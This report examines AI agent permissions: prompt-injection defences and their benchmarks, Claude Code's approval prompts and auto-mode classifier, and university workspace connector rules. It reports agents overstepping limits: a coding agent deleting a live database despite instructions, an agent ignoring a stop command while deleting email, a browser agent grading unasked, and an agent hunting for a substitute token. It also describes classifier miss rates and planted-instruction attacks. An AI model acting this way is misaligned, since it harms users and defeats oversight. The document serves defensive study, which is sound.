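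Labels can also accumulate. If the agent reads all 60 essays before it writes anything, every draft might inherit the restrictions on all 60, and the system would refuse to release any draft to a student. The TA could make an exception for each draft, but then she would again have to check the text herself.

Such a system also takes more work to adopt. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design. With Fides, another system of this kind, somebody must label the data sources in advance.

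### Removing tools the current step doesn't need

AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and Giloni, 2026) reduces the number of dangerous calls an agent can attempt. Before the agent is deployed, AgenTRIM analyzes its tools' code and records of earlier runs to determine what the tools do. During a task, it offers the agent only the tools for the current step and checks each call against the task's progress so far. Betser and colleagues report that this substantially reduced successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while task performance stayed high.

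The feedback agent would have the reading tool when it started each essay, and the drafting tool would replace it once the agent had the text. The agent would never have access to the tool for changing grades.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that a planted instruction, a mistaken plan or a single slip can lead an agent to use any dangerous tool it can see. Its design therefore hides such a tool until the step requires it and there is trusted evidence that somebody authorized its use.

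Agents also choose overly powerful tools when no attacker is involved. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites tests called ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, especially after a temporary failure. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when it encountered a credential mismatch and looked for another token.

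Filtering tools by name alone is too crude. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that picked the tools once, before the task began, and ignored their arguments. It blocked fewer attacks than Progent and interfered with more legitimate work, because it could only allow or remove a whole tool. AgenTRIM's checks on individual calls should help. Still, the call that copied student 104's essay used the right tool at the right step, so hiding the other tools wouldn't have stopped it.

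Surapani and colleagues suggest also applying least privilege to the data a tool returns. The submissions gateway could remove names and other sensitive fields before the agent sees an essay. That would make a leak less damaging, but the gateway couldn't easily remove mentions of an illness from an essay about that illness.

### Testing what an agent could still do

If an agent has permission to edit every grade but never tries to, an ordinary test run won't reveal the problem, because it shows only what the agent did. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue in their survey that tests should also count the unauthorized effects that remain possible. They want test environments in which permissions change partway through, services time out and several agents compete, because successful runs rarely expose those problems. They would also record wrongly refused actions, requests for approval, delays and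 the computing power used.

Sharma and colleagues built a test of this kind, called Ajar, on top of AgentDojo. For each task, Ajar generates calls that the task needs and others that it doesn't, such as reading the wrong file or paying the wrong person. It then checks whether the defence would allow each call, without waiting for an agent to try it. Ajar weights unneeded calls by the harm they would do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment.

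The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules, permissions or plans. The first row, for comparison, uses a perfect list of the tools each task needs and puts no limits on the tools' arguments.

| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed | Planted attacks it would permit, out of 609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect list of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | 99 |
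| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 |

Checking arguments clearly matters, since all three systems left much less open than even a perfect list of tool names. The differences in the first column are too small to rank the systems, because each figure comes from a single run and AC4A's result ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% when the researchers repeated the test. AgentDojo's checks could also confirm only 27% of the labels for whether a call should pass, so the researchers had to rely on their own rules for the other 73%.

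The last column counts attacks whose calls the defence would have allowed, even if the agent ignored the instruction. Zhou and Zhang worry about such unused permissions because a different agent, or a better attack, could use them.

In one banking task, for example, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed that change, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0.01. AC4A did the same with Sonnet 5. CaMeL refused both amounts.

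Ajar also shows that updating the rules helps Progent block unneeded calls. When Sharma and colleagues kept the first set of rules fixed, the weighted share of unneeded calls that Progent allowed rose from 10.3% to about 16%, while the share of needed calls it allowed hardly changed. But in 16 cases, the updates caused Progent to allow a legitimate call at one point in a task and refuse the same call at another, although the task could properly be done in either order.

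Ajar checks one call at a time and doesn't change a user's permissions during a task, so it covers only part of what the survey recommends. A university could run a similar check on the feedback agent's three rules before giving the agent any essays. Staff would propose calls that should fail: reading another course, changing a grade, messaging the class, opening an essay on 19 December, and saving one student's private details in another's feedback. The rules would refuse the first four but allow the fifth.

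### Delay and the work of writing rules

There is little evidence on how much delay these checks add. The papers on Progent and AC4A give no timings. Sharma and colleagues say they didn't measure delay or how much computing the defences they tested used, but they note that every defence uses a language model somewhere, which adds to both. MiniScope's measured slowdown was small, but that result doesn't apply to systems that call a language model during the task.

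Progent calls a model after each tool call to check whether the rules might need to change, which adds some delay. For a class of 60, the feedback agent would make at least 120 tool calls, one to read each essay and one to save each draft, so Progent would add at least 120 short model calls. The TA could avoid them by using the three fixed rules and turning updates off. Even with updates on, the delay would hardly matter for drafts that the agent prepares overnight.

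None of these papers reports how many hours people spent writing rules, but the kind of work differs. A developer can add Progent to an agent with a few lines of code. A user who can't change the agent can route its calls through a separate Progent program, but this doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

AC4A requires more work from whoever runs the application. Someone has to define the tree of resources, the actions, the function that subtracts one permission from another, and the permission each call requires. Web pages also need a configuration file. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. They consider this upkeep AC4A's biggest practical limitation. For Canvas, it would make the most sense for Instructure to write the definitions and configuration file, since a university that wrote its own would have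 to check them whenever Instructure changed the product. Writing three Progent rules for a single feedback agent would be far less work.

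## Approval prompts in coding agents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database behind a customer's application, though he had told it to change nothing. Coding agents write and run software, and their makers have tried approval prompts on a larger scale than anyone else.

The customer's instruction was only text in the language model's context, along with the code, the error messages and the rest of the conversation, and the model could give it too little weight. The database never received the instruction, and it carried out the deletion command because the agent's credential allowed it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a similar case. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told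 it to.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production databases. An agent can still run a destructive command on the development copy, but the live data survives even if the agent ignores its instructions and nobody is watching.

An approval prompt also works better than an instruction because the software blocks the action until somebody answers, so the agent can't skip the prompt. The protection still depends on how carefully the person reads it.

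### How Claude Code decides when to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. In its original default mode, it asks the user for approval before doing either. Anthropic has added several ways to reduce the number of these prompts.

Users and administrators can write rules that allow an action, deny it or require a prompt. According to Yan, the rules can cover tools, commands, file paths, web domains and MCP servers. The application enforces the rules, so the model can't override them. But a rule can be much broader than it looks. If a research group allows every command that starts with "python", it has allowed anything a Python program can do, including deleting files.

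A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what an agent can do. Anthropic describes a sandbox in which the user sets limits on files and network connections in advance, and Claude Code can then work within them without asking about each command. A group could let the agent write to one project folder and connect to one code library. The drawback is that somebody has to adjust the sandbox whenever the agent needs something new.

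Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, hands most approvals to a classifier, a language model that judges the agent's actions. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Large organizations on the Enterprise plan still had to turn it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

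Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the checks fit together. Suppose a research assistant asks Claude Code to repair a script that plots survey results:

1. The agent reads the script. Reading can't change anything, so the action goes ahead without a check by the classifier.
2. It edits the script. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the assistant can review and undo them with version control.
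3. It runs the script with a shell command. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is told to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. The script fails with a login error, and the agent starts searching other files for a token. The classifier's default rules block this. The agent gets the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way.

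Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks useful information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

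Users can also bypass permissions altogether, which turns off both the prompts and the classifier.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic produced or commissioned everything in this table. Its figures warrant some caution because the company sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent run for longer.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Date of publication | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
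| prompts that users approved | 93% | undated, when auto mode was new | not given |
| prompts that users approved | 97% | August 2026 | not given |
| fall in prompts with a sandbox | 84% | October 2025 | internal testing |
| harmless actions the classifier refused | 0.4% | undated, when auto mode was new | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff |
| real overreaching actions it approved | 17% | same | 52 actions |
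| invented attempts to leak data it approved | 5.7% | same | 1,000 attempts |
| dangerous commands that people caught | 13.6% | August 2026 | 1,053 paid testers |
| the same commands, caught by the classifier | 89% | August 2026 | 1,053 commands |

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless, because most prompts may concern harmless commands. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude asks for approval. That comparison is also weak evidence of carelessness, since a developer may reject a plan because she dislikes the design.

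The experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of the 143 that testers refused. In 110 cases, the command would have got past both the tester and the classifier.

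Testers also became less careful as they saw more prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so some of this drop may reflect differences between the people who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so a developer protecting her own database would probably block more than 13.6% of them, though the experiment can't show how many more.

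Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published on 8 October 2025, reports the 84% fall in permission prompts. At that rate, a developer who used to get 100 prompts would get about 16. Those 16 should also be more worth reading, because the agent would be asking to go outside the limits she had set.

The classifier's mistakes reflect a choice about how much to interrupt people. The quick first check alone refused 8.5% of harmless actions and approved 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second check cut refusals of harmless actions to 0.4%, or about 810 fewer per 10,000, but raised approvals of overreaching actions to 17%, more than twice the earlier rate.

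That test covered only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

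Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions.

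Tests by outside companies focused on attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permissions bypassed, so the classifier explains little of that result.

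### How prompts produce static grants

Each approved prompt is a small dynamic permission, but many users tire of answering prompts and replace them with static grants. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules such as "allow anything in Python", which it considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command.

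Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. A security team that turns on prompts for everyone may therefore end up with many laptops that have broad standing grants nobody reviewed as a policy.

Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. The broad rules come back when the user switches to another mode.

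### What people do with permission requests

Independent studies support the claim that people tire of prompts, though the people in them did better than Anthropic's testers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones are probably worse.

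One developer complained that agents stop being faster when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Three-quarters of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or let it act as the machine's administrator (56.1%).

Nearly all of them (98.1%) were comfortable with read-only access, which makes sense for code. Auto mode also lets the agent read files without a classifier check. Unchecked reading would be a poor default for student records, so a university would need to block access to those files with a deny rule or a sandbox.

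Yan tested people without a software background, who are closer to most university staff. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the actions a model referred to them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

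| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| average time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Reusable rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people usually put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without further prompts.

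It isn't clear why the people with rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for private data no longer got prompts about it, so the people still answering may have been more permissive to begin with. That explains only part of the difference, because 19 of all 35 people in the group (54%) let the agent read private messages, compared with 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one.

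The middle column shows where model review fell short. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since calling the airport to confirm a flight, for example, carries little risk. Yan's 59.6% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, partly for this reason and partly because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and participants saw no more than 18 of them.

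Plain-language rules are hard to enforce too. A rule such as "never delete" works only if the software can identify which tools can delete things. Yan had a language model classify tools from their descriptions, and simulated "never" rules based on its labels failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked. This problem didn't affect the participants' results, because Yan had checked the labels in their simulation by hand.

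In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could do little to inspect or control. The researchers also reviewed 21 proposed systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, precise rules and predictable enforcement.

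### Learning what a user would approve

Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would share with a future personal assistant. A model trained on their answers predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. A system could therefore apply the high-confidence predictions automatically and ask the user about the rest.

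*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested a language model's decisions on mobile app permissions. The personalized decisions matched the user's own 70.42% of the time. After considering people's feedback on the disagreements, the researchers put the success rate between 79% and 99%. So the model was sometimes right when the user's first answer was wrong, but in rare cases its decision was less safe than the user's.

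Predictions like these inherit the weaknesses of the decisions they are based on. If a developer approved 97 of her last 100 prompts without reading them, a model trained on those answers will learn to approve nearly everything. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user may also be willing to share data she has no right to share, so a TA's past choices can't authorize an agent to read another student's file.

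*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways to involve the user in permission decisions. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, the system first applies the user's standing rules, then sends any call those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which may consult the user. The researchers built six such assistants and tested them in three scenarios. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help could reduce users' mental effort, but no design was best in every scenario.

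One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. This reduces the number of prompts, but Yan notes that in the Janus tests a rule that suited one case might not fit a later one. For example, a TA who approves sending one file to a colleague may not want the agent to send that colleague every file. The tests used three simulated users instead of real people, so they could model a user tiring of prompts only in the way the researchers programmed.

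### The dispute over constant review

US government officials disagree about how much a person should be involved. At a discussion in Washington on 21 October, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have agents do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

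Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than it seems. Phogat did not specify whether a person should approve each action or oversee the work more generally. Rojas did not want agents to run freely, and said he would not give an agent his own privileges or roles.

The evidence is against constant review if that means a prompt for every action. The TA's feedback agent makes at least two tool calls per essay, or at least 120 for her class of 60. Participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds per decision, so 120 prompts would take her about 16 minutes. She would have answered 50 of them by the 25th essay. If an instruction hidden in the 40th essay made the agent try to change a grade, she might by then be approving prompts by habit, as Anthropic's testers did. A rule that denies grade changes would stop the attempt without a prompt.

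Prompts still make sense for rare, serious actions, such as releasing feedback to the whole class. Practitioners say they pay more attention to such requests, and one prompt per assignment is unlikely to tire anyone. But some prompts appear only because the agent lacks a permission its task needs, and each one uses up a little of the person's attention.

Rojas's approach works only if somebody sets the right limits beforehand. Many Claude Code users allowed far too much, and most of Yan's participants put off the decision. A classifier can't fully make up for poor or missing limits because, as Anthropic points out, any defence based on probabilities will sometimes miss. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can reach.

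Monitoring doesn't replace such limits either. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for a person to read an alert and respond. A later report is useful if the institution can restore a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a student's medical note. Writing and maintaining limits also takes staff time, which Rojas said agencies lack. A shared template for a common job would help, because staff could check it once and use it for many agents.

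Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It describes auto mode as better for users who would otherwise skip permissions, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully.

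## University AI workspaces and their connector rules

Many universities now give students and staff an AI workspace, a version of a commercial AI product that the university's administrators configure. One example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu. Administrators can turn off a connector, a link that lets the product read from or act in another system. Nobody in the workspace can then use that connector, whatever they type in a prompt.

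Universities also publish guidance asking people to give agents little access and to remove it afterwards. The settings work even when a user is careless, but most of them apply to the whole workspace. Rules about a single task appear mainly in the guidance, which works only if each user follows it. An agent working in a browser where the user has already signed in doesn't need the workspace at all.

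### What Chico State and Michigan State turn off

Chico State's *Overview of ChatGPT Edu Workspace Settings*, last modified in May 2026, lists the defaults at California State University, Chico. Two of them keep ChatGPT from contacting outside systems:

- GPT Actions cannot reach any outside address. Users can build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and files, and Actions let it call other services through their APIs.
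- Code that ChatGPT runs has no network access. A student can have it analyze a spreadsheet, but the code cannot send the results to another site.

A user who needs GPT Actions for a particular domain can submit a support ticket. The overview doesn't specify who decides or whether approval applies to one custom GPT or the whole campus. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions*, however, rules out access to ChatGPT's API for privacy reasons and invites people with a new idea to submit an "Innovation Request" instead.

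Web search and deep research, which gathers material from many sources, stay on. They leave a small risk of a leak, because search queries leave the workspace and a planted instruction might lead the AI to include private details in one.

According to Michigan State University's *Generative AI Platforms*, the university has disabled OpenAI's Atlas AI web browser and all third-party connectors, such as those for Google Drive and Slack. Anyone who needs a connector for teaching, research or administration can send the IT department a justification and an intended use. IT staff then decide case by case, based on data security and university policy.

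Chico State's overview has no entry for connectors or Atlas, and Michigan State's page has none for GPT Actions or network access for code, so it is impossible to tell which workspace is stricter overall. Michigan State's settings don't cover every agent the university offers. Its ChatGPT Edu subscription includes the Codex extension, a coding agent that runs inside programming tools on the user's own computer and may not need a connector to read the files there.

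Neither page lists a Canvas connection that the TA's feedback agent could use. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu*, a guide to role-based access control for administrators, doesn't include Canvas in its list of connectors, though it does include custom connectors built with MCP. If Chico State approved its Canvas address for a custom GPT, the GPT could contact Canvas, but its token would still determine what it could do there.

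The TA could instead upload the essays by hand, if the university's data rules allow it. This permission is narrow because ChatGPT gets only the files she picks and cannot change a grade. But she has to upload all 60 essays herself, and at Chico State they stay in her chat history until she deletes them or leaves the university.

### Drafting without sending

San José State, which is in the same university system as Chico State, describes finer limits. According to its *ChatGPT Plugins*, students and staff can use a set of connectors in autumn 2026, but the university has turned off some operations in most of them, following guidance from the system's central office.

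| Connector | ChatGPT can | ChatGPT cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | search and read mail, write drafts | send, forward or delete mail |
| Google Calendar | create and change events | delete events |
| Google Drive | read, create and upload files | share, delete or overwrite files |
| SharePoint | read and upload files, create sharing links | delete, move or overwrite files |
| Slack | read messages, write drafts, upload files | send, edit or delete messages |
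| Zoom | find meetings and recordings | schedule or change meetings |

These limits would stop a simple attack. If an email contained a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, ChatGPT could write the draft, but a person would have to send it. Other permitted operations might still leak information. An agent could create a sharing link to a private file or, if the connector allows outside guests, put private text in a calendar event and invite an outsider.

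The limits restrict which operations ChatGPT can perform, but still give it access to a wide range of data. It can search every message in a connected mailbox, even when the task concerns only one. Each user has to opt in and can disconnect at any time, but San José State University warns that disconnecting doesn't automatically delete information already in a conversation.

Michigan State's default keeps a hidden instruction from reaching a mailbox through a connector, but it also means nobody can ask ChatGPT to find an old email without first making a request to IT. San José State's choice looks reasonable for mail and calendars, where a person can check a draft before sending it. It would protect student records less well because it doesn't limit what ChatGPT can read.

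### Permissions for groups and overlapping roles

A workspace can also give different people different functions. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu* includes a set of permissions for faculty, a group that may share custom GPTs publicly after training, and a pilot role for testing new settings. Vanderbilt University turns on extra functions for individual users. Under its *OpenAI EDU (ChatGPT) New Feature Request*, the function stays on until somebody submits another request to remove it, so the grant is static.

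Some connectors also let the user limit which data the AI can access. BYU's *How to Enable ChatGPT Connectors* explains that a user who connects GitHub can choose which repositories to include. A research assistant could give ChatGPT access to one project without sharing the rest of her lab's code, but only if she selects that repository instead of including them all.

Group permissions fit badly with campus roles because one person often has several. ManageEngine (2026), an IT management software vendor, counts graduate TAs, who are both students and employees, among the obstacles to good access rules. If a university allowed a connector for teaching staff but not students, a TA in the staff group could also use it for her own coursework, because her access would depend on her account rather than the role she was acting in.

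Her roles also end at different times. According to Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ and Support Resources*, the university revokes access when a person leaves, so a TA whose appointment ends in December keeps her account if she is still a student. She may lose access to the course in Canvas, but the essays she uploaded in October are still in her chat history.

### Who approves a connection

Georgia's rules depend on which system the AI product would connect to. University of Georgia's *Integration Request Guidelines for AI Tools*, from June 2026, covers four products, including ChatGPT Edu and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The university divides requests as follows:

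- For the university's own Microsoft or Google accounts, a security team that simulates attacks has to test the connection and sign it off.
- For central systems such as Banner, the student information system, the request needs approval from university leadership, governance committees and data stewards. A data steward is an official responsible for a kind of university data.
- For other systems with student data, such as Kaltura, which handles video, staff check the protections in the contract, and data stewards must also approve.
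- For systems without sensitive data, such as the scheduling tool Calendly, the decision belongs to the person who runs the system.
- A connection to a personal account needs no such approval if it exposes no university data.

This sends the most sensitive requests to the people who know the data and spares committees the trivial ones. But Georgia's guidelines set no end date for an approval, and they exclude agents that people install on university machines. Steward review also needs a clear owner for each kind of data. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Current State of Play* attributes much of the delay in university governance to leaders who cannot agree on who is responsible for what.

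The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) sorts AI tools by what they can do. Tier 1 tools answer questions and get light oversight. Tier 2 tools are assistants inside the university's existing software, and a person approves what they do. Tier 3 tools use connectors, browser sessions or local files to take actions. Tier 4 systems coordinate work across the university with little or no human involvement, and they also need executive review.

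A tool can change tiers when somebody turns on a new function. ChatGPT might start in tier 1 and move to tier 3 once it has a connector that changes files, even though its name and contract stay the same. Changing the tier corrects the common mistake of approving a product once and treating every later function as approved too. But the tiers are too coarse to set permissions, because an agent that drafts comments in one course and an agent that edits grades in every course could both be in tier 3.

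The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* requires the security staff who assess vendors to review each use of university data, and to review an approved use again if it changes significantly. They must also review the system whenever the product changes, including when it gets a new model version. If each of four products changed every two months, staff would do 24 product reviews a year, not counting reviews of new uses.

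### What universities leave to users

The University of Vermont comes close to asking for dynamic permissions. Its *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated on 31 August 2026, tells users to give an agent only the files and applications a task needs, and to remove the access when the task ends. The university's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* adds that nobody should grant an agent broad or persistent access. This is sound advice, but if a user forgets to remove the access, the agent keeps it as a static grant.

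The University of Vermont has also written technical limits for one agent. Its *Claude Code Managed Settings* (2026) describes settings that will block Claude Code from reading common locations for passwords and keys, or make it ask first. The settings will also stop the agent from approving new permissions for itself and, on Macs, add a sandbox. Users can request an exception through a support ticket. At the end of August, the university planned to install the settings on its own machines within weeks. It warned that they protect only well-known locations and can't guarantee that the agent won't reach sensitive data.

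Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, has the most detailed guidance. Its *Agentic AI Guidelines* starts from the rule that an agent must never reach data or functions that the user who authorized it could not reach. This rule alone does little to limit the TA's agent, because the TA can edit grades. Wharton therefore also wants users to be able to choose what an agent may do and for how long, and each system to offer agents a separate MCP interface that gives them only part of the user's access.

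Wharton's rules also cover the AI product's own data storage. Wharton would allow student records only in a workspace that has contractual protection and keeps no copy of the data, and it allows no AI workspace for data in its highest risk class. Chico State's default of unlimited chat history would not meet Wharton's requirement for student records.

Much of this is still a proposal. Wharton's example of an MCP interface for Canvas is hypothetical, and the guidelines suggest wording for a policy that the school would prefer the wider university to adopt.

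The table separates limits that software enforces from instructions that users have to follow.

| Rule | How it works | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chico State: no outside GPT Actions, no network for code | technical limit | the whole workspace |
| Michigan State University: no Atlas, no connectors by default | technical limit | the whole workspace |
| San José State University: draft mail but don't send it | technical limit | one connector, for all its users |
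| Vanderbilt University: extra functions on request | technical limit | one user |
| BYU: only chosen GitHub repositories | technical limit, set by the user | one user's connection |
| University of Vermont: Claude Code settings | technical limit, once installed | one agent on university machines |
| University of Georgia: approval before connecting | staff review | one connection |
| University of Vermont: remove access after the task | instruction | one task |

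Vermont's last rule is the only one in the table that covers a single task, and it is an instruction rather than a setting. Carnegie Mellon University similarly tells ChatGPT Edu users to revoke a connector's permissions as soon as they finish a sensitive task. A setting that revoked them automatically would be a dynamic permission, but none of these universities describes one.

### Agents in a signed-in browser

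A browser agent clicks and types in web pages as a person would. When a TA signs in with her password and second factor, the university gives her browser a session, which lets her open more pages without signing in again. An agent she starts in that browser uses the same session, so it can reach everything she can: all her courses, the gradebook, her messages and often other university systems that share the sign-in.

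No administrator has to approve a connector, and no token limits the agent to one course. Any change the agent made would appear under her name, as with a Canvas token. The university can't prevent this by turning off Atlas in its workspace, because she can install another company's browser.

EdTech Magazine's *What Can Higher Ed IT Do About the Agentic AI Cheating Crisis?* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a tool called Einstein offered to log in to Canvas every day, watch a student's lectures, write papers and submit homework. Agents that use staff accounts pose a different danger. University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* repeats a report that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, logged in to Canvas as a TA and started grading and writing feedback without being asked. The report is secondhand, but the TA's session would certainly have allowed Comet to do this.

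Universities mostly respond with instructions. The University of Missouri System tells people not to open Canvas with an unapproved agent. The University of Kansas's *AI Agents* forbids agents from controlling active sessions in critical systems and recommends Microsoft's Copilot Studio, with an IT review before anyone deploys a custom agent. Kansas's examples of critical systems include clinical, personnel, finance and research systems but not Canvas, although it also warns that an agent could change grades. Wharton's proposed policy is broader and would ban agents from any session that uses the university's sign-in.

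### What a university can detect or block

The makers of learning management systems (LMSs) say they can't enforce these bans. Blackboard says no LMS company can reliably detect an AI agent with current technology, let alone block one. *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy*, from Anthology, the company behind Blackboard, explains that an agent uses the student's own account, so its activity looks like the student's.

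A document on Foothill College's website proposes that the college's district join a request for Instructure to detect and block AI agents in Canvas. Users made the same request on Instructure's community site in *[Account Settings] Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, and complained that an earlier request had been labeled "Will Not Consider".

Cursive's *Agent Detection via a Multi-Layered Signal Interpretation System* calls the claim that agents are undetectable "a lie". Cursive sells software that looks for signs of an agent in how a user types and works. The software may catch some agents, since Wharton also expects to catch those that behave in ways no human could, but many agents imitate human patterns. Cursive's commercial interest is another reason to test its claim independently, and the test should also count students wrongly accused.

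Universities can still block some agents in some places:

| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| a fresh sign-in before opening a sensitive system | an agent opening payroll through an existing session | an agent whose user signs in for it |
| blocking known addresses and program names | agents that run on known servers or identify themselves | agents that use the user's own browser and address |
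| controls on university-owned computers | known agents that users try to install or run | agents on students' own laptops |
| a locked-down browser for exams | some AI tools during the exam | agents used for ordinary coursework |

A fresh sign-in is probably the most useful of these for sensitive systems. Wharton already uses it for Workday, which holds personnel and payroll data, and recommends considering it for systems with student records. It would be irritating in Canvas, which people open many times a day. An agent could also still act after the user had signed in.

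Exam software can be more specific. The University of Missouri System (2025) reported in September that when a student opens Chrome's "Homework Help" panel during an online exam monitored by Honorlock, she can't continue until she closes it. Honorlock can do this because it looks for a particular feature on the student's screen, whereas Canvas receives only the requests that her browser sends.

Wharton also suggests comparing logs to find unapproved agents. An approved request would appear in the logs of the AI product, the MCP interface and the system holding the data. If a request is missing only from the AI product's log, an unapproved agent probably sent it. Wharton also treats a request that appears only in the data system's log as unapproved agent access. But the user's own clicks appear only in that log too, so comparing logs won't reveal a browser agent unless something else marks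 its requests as automated.

The surest way to keep agents out of an exam is to hold it in person. However, California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that returning to in-person supervision or handwritten exams would be hardest on working adults, students with disabilities and those who depend on online courses.

### Queues, lost functions and unapproved tools

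Measured waiting times for connector requests don't appear to be public, so a lecturer with a deadline can't plan around them. Michigan State University promises an invitation to ChatGPT Edu within 24 to 48 hours of an order, but that covers the licence, not a connector review. Michigan State, Chico State, Georgia and Minnesota also don't publish how many exceptions people request, how many they refuse, or how many hours staff spend on them.

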